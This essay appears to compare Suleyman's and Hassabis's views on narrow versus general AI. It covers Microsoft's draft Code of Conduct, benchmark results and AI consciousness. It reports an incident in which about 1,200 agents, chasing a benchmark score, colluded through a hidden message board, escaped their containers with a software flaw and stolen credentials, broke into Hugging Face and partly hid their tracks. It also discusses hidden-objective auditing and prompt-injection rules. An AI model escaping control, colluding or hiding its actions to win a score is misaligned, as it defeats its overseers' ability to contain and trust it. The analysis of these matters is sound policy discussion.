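Suleyman's summary in the essay is more flattering to MAI-DxO than the paper is. He writes that it reached 85%, while doctors "max out at about 20%" and need many more expensive tests. But 20% was the doctors' average, so some did better. The version that reached 85% also spent more than twice as much per case as the doctors did. The version that cost less than the doctors reached 80%, still four times their average.

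o3 scored 79% by itself, which is a bigger problem for his argument. Nearly all the diagnostic skill came from the general-purpose model, and the panel of five mainly made diagnosis cheaper. MAI-DxO is a narrow use of a general system, so somebody had to build the general system first. AlphaFold is a much purer example of what Suleyman says he wants.

Suleyman could answer that the limits belong in the product. Inside MAI-DxO, o3 can ask questions, order tests and name a disease, but it cannot send emails or move money. This is a sensible way to make today's models safer, but it would give less protection with a superintelligent model, which might find a way out of the product. The company that owned the model could also still use it for something else.

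### The Code of Conduct

The essay does not say how much autonomy is too much or who decides. Microsoft published a partial answer on 14 September 2026 in the draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which sets out how the company's own MAI models should behave. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*) and took five to six months to prepare (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

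A chain of command settles conflicts between instructions. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, explains that the Code comes first, then the policies of operators, then the preferences of users. An operator is a person or organisation that builds a product on an MAI model. For example, a bank could tell its customer assistant to discuss only banking, and a customer could not override that limit. But the bank could not authorise anything the Code forbids. The Code's bans include cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and deepfakes, according to Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей*.

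The most specific rules concern human control. A model must never resist when people interrupt, correct, override or shut it down. It must not hide its actions from human auditors, and Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, adds that it must not hide its reasoning either. When it works by itself, it must stop at an agreed point and get new permission before continuing. It should have no more access to a computer system than the job requires. By default, it should give no authority to instructions it reads on web pages, in files or in messages from other AI systems. This rule addresses a common attack in which someone hides commands in text that an AI agent is likely to read.

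If a model can finish a task only by seriously breaking the Code, it should fail the task. Two months earlier, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and some tried to cover their tracks. Suleyman (2026) recounts in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* that they had been told to get the highest possible score on a benchmark. Under Microsoft's draft, an agent that got a perfect score this way would have failed.

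凤凰网's *微软公布AI控制行为准则* (2026) reports that the draft also describes Microsoft's AI as not conscious, declines to seek legal personhood for it, and rejects the idea that models might have welfare or rights. Anthropic, by contrast, says it is very uncertain whether its model Claude could be conscious. Suleyman includes Microsoft's position in a document about control because he believes a model that thought it had rights would be much harder to control.

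Microsoft gave the public six weeks, until late October, to comment. It asked, among other things, whether AI should respect limits that users set for themselves and how AI should treat people in a vulnerable state. The company promised a revised version of the September draft towards the end of 2026. Hennis notes that Microsoft was not yet training its models on the draft and intended the revision to guide development from 2027. Suleyman told Reuters that training would follow the consultation.

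The Code answers part of the complaint that Suleyman's limits are vague. An outside tester could check whether an agent stops when it should or tampers with its logs. Ordinary software can also enforce some of the rules from outside the model, by cutting off its access at the agreed stopping point. But the promise never to resist shutdown depends on training that works. Suleyman calls this alignment in his essay, where he wrote that nobody had a reassuring way to guarantee it. Hennis points out that the draft describes the Code as a "north star" and does not guarantee that present models follow it.

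The rules also restrict what a model does more than what it can do. They would let Microsoft build a very general model as long as it behaved well, and the company already seems to be heading that way. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Is Exploiting Legal Fears to Sell Its Powerful New AI Model* lists the models that Suleyman introduced at Microsoft's Build conference in 2026. Several do one job, such as transcribing speech or generating images. But the most prominent, MAI-Thinking-1, is a reasoning model that Microsoft AI advertises for "the complex problems that matter most", and it is hard to tell apart from what any other leading laboratory sells.

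Hennis found another gap in the glossary, which says the Code does not cover other companies' models just because Microsoft uses or hosts them. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, so its customers can use some of the most capable systems in the world without any of Suleyman's rules applying to those systems.

### Staying behind the frontier

Suleyman described another form of restraint at a *Fortune* conference on 7 December 2026. He said that Microsoft was deliberately about two months, maybe three, behind the "absolute frontier" because "the cost of being at the absolute frontier is very high" (Lichtenberg 2026, *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*).

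He may have meant this as a way to save money rather than as a safety policy, although he had just said that safety, alignment and containment were the only thing that mattered. In April 2025 he told CNBC that Microsoft aimed to be a close second, three to six months behind the leaders, because frontier models cost so much to build and it was cheaper to let others go first. At that time the OpenAI contract limited him anyway. In November 2025, when the contract no longer limited him, he told Goldman and Kahn that he wanted a team "focused on developing the absolute frontier" and that getting fully onto that path would take several years. The most likely explanation is that Microsoft is behind partly because it started late, and that Suleyman sees some advantages in staying behind.

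Going second has a safety benefit, because a follower can learn from the leaders' accidents. Microsoft had time to study the Hugging Face break-in before it built agents of similar ability. But three months is very little time for that, and a company that stays three months behind still builds everything the leaders build. The delay is also less of a disadvantage for Microsoft than it would be for most companies, since Microsoft can offer customers OpenAI's newest models in the meantime.

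Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute says Suleyman's position is the closest to his own, but he doubts that even this much restraint can last. Microsoft has a duty to its shareholders and has spent vast sums on AI, so he expects it to face heavy pressure to drop its limits if rivals make money from superintelligence without them. Suleyman told Bloomberg in December 2025 that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape human control. Keeping that promise requires a test for when a system has become too dangerous, and the essay does not contain one.

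Suleyman concedes much of this. He writes that less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely, which he calls a "collective action problem", and that solving it will take coordination between companies and governments. He is also betting that people will prefer the AI he wants to build. He may be right about some customers, because a hospital or a bank has good reason to pay for a system that stops when told to. That bet will be harder to win with agents that can work for days without supervision. His limits will cost Microsoft the most there, because such agents are worth more to a business the less often they have to ask for permission.

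## Where they disagree, and what the evidence shows

Hassabis and Suleyman have said little in public about each other, and nearly all of it concerns the person rather than the approach. Their sharpest remarks appeared in a *New York Times* story (reprinted by Deccan Herald) in spring 2024, weeks after Microsoft hired Suleyman. Suleyman said they had "always seen the world differently" but agreed on how important AI would be, and he described their relationship as "a friendly and respectful rivalry". Hassabis thought the talk of rivalry was overblown, and said most of what Suleyman knew about AI "comes from working with me over all these years".

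That was a put-down with some history behind it. An unnamed person who knew about their relationship told the newspaper that Suleyman privately felt Hassabis had betrayed him when Suleyman lost his position at DeepMind in 2019.

By December 2025 the tone was much warmer, at least on Suleyman's side. *Microsoft AI boss Suleyman opens up about his peers* (Ma, 2025) reports that he told Bloomberg Hassabis was a great scientist, "truly exceptional", and still a good friend. He said he had recently texted Hassabis to congratulate him on AlphaFold and on Gemini 3, Google's new general-purpose model. Suleyman had published his essay rejecting the race to AGI only weeks earlier, but a friendly text is weak evidence that his view had changed.

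Neither man seems to have criticised the other's approach by name. Suleyman's objections to the race apply to Google DeepMind as much as to any other laboratory, but he has singled out Anthropic.

The difference between them predates any of these companies. In 2010, after a poker game at a London casino, Hassabis and Suleyman discussed how they could change the world. Hassabis wanted to build the technologies of the future, while Suleyman wanted to improve health care and narrow the gap between rich and poor straight away. Reid Hoffman, who later founded Inflection with Suleyman, told the *New York Times* that Hassabis had persuaded Suleyman that science could serve those aims. If Suleyman always saw AGI as a means to social ends, it is less surprising that he gave it up once he thought safer systems could achieve them.

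### Do the benefits need a general system?

Hassabis says that AI's benefits require general systems, while Suleyman expects domain-specific systems to provide much of the benefit with less danger. But each man's best-known example supports the other's case, because Hassabis's AlphaFold is narrow and Suleyman's MAI-DxO runs on a general model.

Two results from late 2026 are more useful because in both, general models did specialised scientific work. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its models could reason and write code to design new proteins that bind to a chosen target molecule, which is how many medicines work. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026) that about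 11% of the designs worked.

DeepMind built AlphaProteo solely to design protein binders. *De novo design of high-affinity protein binders with AlphaProteo* (Zambaldi et al., 2024) reported success rates between 9% and 88% on seven targets. The two companies used different targets, so the comparison is rough, but OpenAI's general model, GPT-6.2, falls near the bottom of the range for a specialised system two years older. Specialised models also supplied some of GPT-6.2's sequences and helped to choose the candidates.

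The other result is in number theory. Every ordinary whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. In the system that includes √−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). A "class group" measures how badly the rule fails in a given system, and in the 1980s the mathematicians Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each class group should appear. On 2 December 2026 Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of their conjecture. A team of AI agents running an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026).

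These results support Hassabis's view that generality is valuable. Five years ago, a laboratory that wanted AI to design proteins needed a team to build a program for it, and now a general-purpose model can make a respectable attempt. But neither model is AGI by his definition. Suleyman can reply that science is already getting these benefits from systems that fall short of AGI, so they are no reason to build it.

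Hassabis's strongest argument for AGI was that it could find the right question as well as the answer, but neither result tests that claim. Cohen and Lenstra had posed their question forty years earlier. Both tasks also had a clear measure of success, a binding test in one and a valid proof in the other, so they are the kind of problem Hassabis already thought current methods could handle.

Hassabis's case would be much stronger if a general system raised a question that specialists had missed and the answer opened up a new line of research. An easier test would give a specialised program and a general model the same protein targets and budget, and run the general model both with and without specialised tools. A general model that uses narrow tools is most likely to win. That result would suit both companies commercially, but it would undercut Suleyman's hope that narrow systems can replace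 general ones.

### Limits or tests?

Microsoft's draft Code of Conduct restricts how a model may behave, while the standards body that Hassabis proposes would test models before companies release them. The two ideas are compatible. A rule that a model must stop when told to has little effect unless somebody checks that models follow it, and a tester needs to know what the model is supposed to do.

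The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 raises doubts about both men's positions. Suleyman writes that about 1,200 OpenAI agents received the same benchmark task, each in its own supposedly sealed container. They built a message board inside an internal store of software packages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They then combined a previously unknown software flaw with stolen login details to reach the internet. A review before release might not have prevented this, because the agents escaped while working on a benchmark. Limits on agents can also fail, as these containers did.

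Suleyman could answer that an AI built only for medicine wouldn't know how to hack, but that would not cover Microsoft's general models.

In September the argument moved from how to make AI safe to how fast to build it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry and accused them of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so safety measures could catch up, as reported in ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

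Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic permanently, with the same access as employees, so they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards that would limit unchecked progress. He also wanted democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian states, starting with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

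Hassabis wrote on X that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). His July essay had already allowed for a coordinated slowdown.

On 14 September, the day Microsoft published the draft Code, Suleyman told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that "now's the time for coordination", which he defined as "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". He saw obstacles to placing evaluators inside companies, since somebody would have to find a neutral party, decide what the evaluators would do, set a starting date and settle the details with regulators. He declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact that Altman had hinted at. Anthropic's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, had put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity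 at more than 10%, an estimate Suleyman dismissed as "not really a helpful frame".

Hassabis, who wants AGI within a few years, endorsed the direction of a plan to slow down, while Suleyman, who rejects the race, asked for something milder. Commercial interest doesn't explain this very well, because a pause by the leaders would help Microsoft catch up unless the pact also bound the companies behind them. Suleyman's caution may be practical, since his list of obstacles is fair. AI executives had also said that a joint slowdown would need government consent to avoid breaking American antitrust law, and President Trump called the fears exaggerated.

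On disclosure, though, the two men now want much the same thing, and the remaining question is how much outsiders need to see. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. One experiment with one planted goal can't settle the question, but it suggests that a standards body would need something close to the access Amodei offered.

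Outside researchers could also test whether the limits work by giving Microsoft's models and a rival's the same long tasks and counting how often each company's models went beyond their permissions or ignored an order to stop. If Microsoft's models did no better, the Code would have done little beyond stating the company's intentions.

### Could AI be conscious?

Suleyman's answer is no, and he wants companies to stop AI from seeming conscious. In an August 2025 essay on "seemingly conscious AI", quoted by Willison (2025), he called for systems that keep "markers of consciousness" to a minimum and do not claim to have feelings or to want to live independently of people. He feared that people would otherwise start to demand rights for them.

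Suleyman argues from biology that consciousness probably evolved to help living things survive. An animal has to keep its body in a stable condition, and feelings such as hunger and pain help it do that. A language model has no body to keep alive, so he thinks it lacks the basis for feeling anything. He draws on the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who argues that consciousness may depend on being alive.

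In December 2026, Suleyman told Jeremy Kahn on stage at the *Fortune* conference that his working test for consciousness was whether something could suffer, and that suffering required a biological pain network. Kahn mentioned research in which models formed internal patterns that worked somewhat like pain. Suleyman answered that these patterns had no counterpart in biology.

The biological view is respectable, but Suleyman is more certain of it than his evidence justifies. He opens his September essay by stating that AIs are not conscious, but later concedes that the science is not settled. His test is also circular. If only a biological network can suffer, no machine could pass, whatever went on inside it.

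Many philosophers think consciousness depends on how a system works, not what it is made of, a view called functionalism. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) took a version of this view as their working assumption and looked in AI systems for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one.

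Suleyman's second argument, which doesn't depend on the biology, is about control. He thinks a model that has learned to see itself as a being with interests might defend those interests against the people in charge of it. He asks readers to imagine the Hugging Face agents believing they were unfairly imprisoned. The fear is reasonable, but the incident is weak support for it, because the agents broke out in pursuit of a benchmark score and evidently didn't need to believe they had rights.

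Suleyman criticizes the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its model Claude, in which the company says it is unsure whether Claude's interests matter morally. He argues that Anthropic trains Claude on speculation about its inner life, Claude repeats the speculation, and its developers then take this as a sign that Claude may have one. He calls the result "an epistemic hall of mirrors", according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*.

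Anthropic had answered part of this eight months earlier. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that the company does not treat Claude's reports about its consciousness as evidence, because training texts, including the constitution, influence those reports. Suleyman's objection is stronger when applied to the public, because most users will never read that passage and may well be moved by a chatbot that raises the question of whether it has feelings. Several Claude models are also listed as contributors to the constitution, so earlier versions helped write a text used to train later ones.

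Suleyman also dislikes that the constitution invites Claude to act as a "conscientious objector" and refuse to help Anthropic. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy on a podcast, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). But although the constitution allows Claude to refuse a task, it does not allow Claude to deceive people, sabotage their work or resist being shut down. Microsoft's draft Code also requires a model to fail a task rather than seriously break the rules.

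The companies differ more in how they want a model to decide what to do. Anthropic relies heavily on the model's judgement, and a spokesperson told Nolan (2026) that models "need to understand why we want them to behave in certain ways". Microsoft puts more weight on fixed rules and a chain of command.

Anthropic argues that some caution makes sense when no one knows whether Claude feels anything. It has let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, and since October 2026 it has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. When it retired Claude Opus 3, it interviewed the model about its preferences and then gave it a blog. Little is lost by these measures if Claude feels nothing. Suleyman thinks the real harm is the lesson that models learn from them, and when the podcast's host asked whether Microsoft would do anything similar,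 he said, "No. Not while I'm around."

Suleyman has told Reuters that he shares Anthropic's focus on managing AI safely (Dastin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness*). He also has a business interest in the dispute. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic, but Constantin notes that in June Suleyman said he wanted to "eliminate" what Microsoft pays for Anthropic's models.

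Hassabis has stayed out of this quarrel and treats machine consciousness as an open question. In April 2025 he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that no current system seemed conscious to him, but that a conscious machine was possible in theory. He also gave some weight to biology, saying that people assume others are conscious partly because they behave alike and partly because they have the same kind of brain, and that a machine could share only the behaviour.

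Hassabis also sees the puzzle of consciousness as a reason to build AGI. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he and three co-authors suggested that comparing an artificial mind with the brain might help to explain creativity, dreams and perhaps one day consciousness. If a machine could do everything a person can, scientists could look for anything the brain has that the machine lacks.

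The comparison is an attractive idea, but it could show how a machine and a brain differ without showing whether the machine feels anything. By then, somebody might already have built a conscious machine. If Suleyman is wrong about biology, his plan to train models never to mention feelings would hide the evidence of any feelings without removing them.

There is no accepted test for consciousness, so this part of the disagreement could last a long time. The argument about control is easier to test. A laboratory could train two otherwise identical models, one with the passages on welfare and one without, and see which was more likely to resist correction or shutdown.

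### When will it arrive?

At first sight the two men also disagree about dates, with Suleyman expecting the big change sooner. They are mostly forecasting different things.

| Forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, February 2026 | AI fully automates most tasks that people do at a computer | February to August 2027 |
| Suleyman, December 2026 | AI exceeds human-level performance on "many, if not most" digital knowledge work tasks | Probably 2027, 2028 at the latest |
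| Hassabis, June 2026 | AGI, with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind | About 2030, plus or minus a year |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | The same | 2028 or 2029 |

If knowledge work consisted of 1,000 equally important tasks, a system that beat people at 600 of them would satisfy Suleyman's December forecast, even if it failed at the other 400. But it would not pass Hassabis's test, which rules out any system with even one persistent weakness.

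Any system that met Hassabis's definition of AGI would also be better than most people at most office work, so Suleyman's milestone has to come first or at the same time, and his predicted dates are in fact earlier. Someone could consistently believe that AI will overtake people at most digital tasks in 2027 and reach AGI in 2030.

Suleyman's dates for AGI itself have been close to Hassabis's. In December 2024 he told The Verge that it was plausible within five to seven years, or between late 2029 and the end of 2031. He based this on how many more generations of chips he thought it would need. He may well expect it sooner now, since he told the *Fortune* audience that training runs with 1,000 times today's computation were already "baked into the system".

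Suleyman's forecasts have become a little more cautious during 2026, while Hassabis's have moved closer. In February Suleyman told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most computer work, including accounting, law, marketing and project management. By December he had dropped the claim about full automation and extended his forecast to 2028. Automating a task is harder than doing it better than a person, because a company also has to trust the system, connect it to its records and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

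Suleyman's February forecast ends in August 2027, so it will be the first that anyone can check. The December version will be harder to judge because "many, if not most" could mean 30% of tasks or 60%, and because he has not said whether AI has to beat an average worker or an expert.
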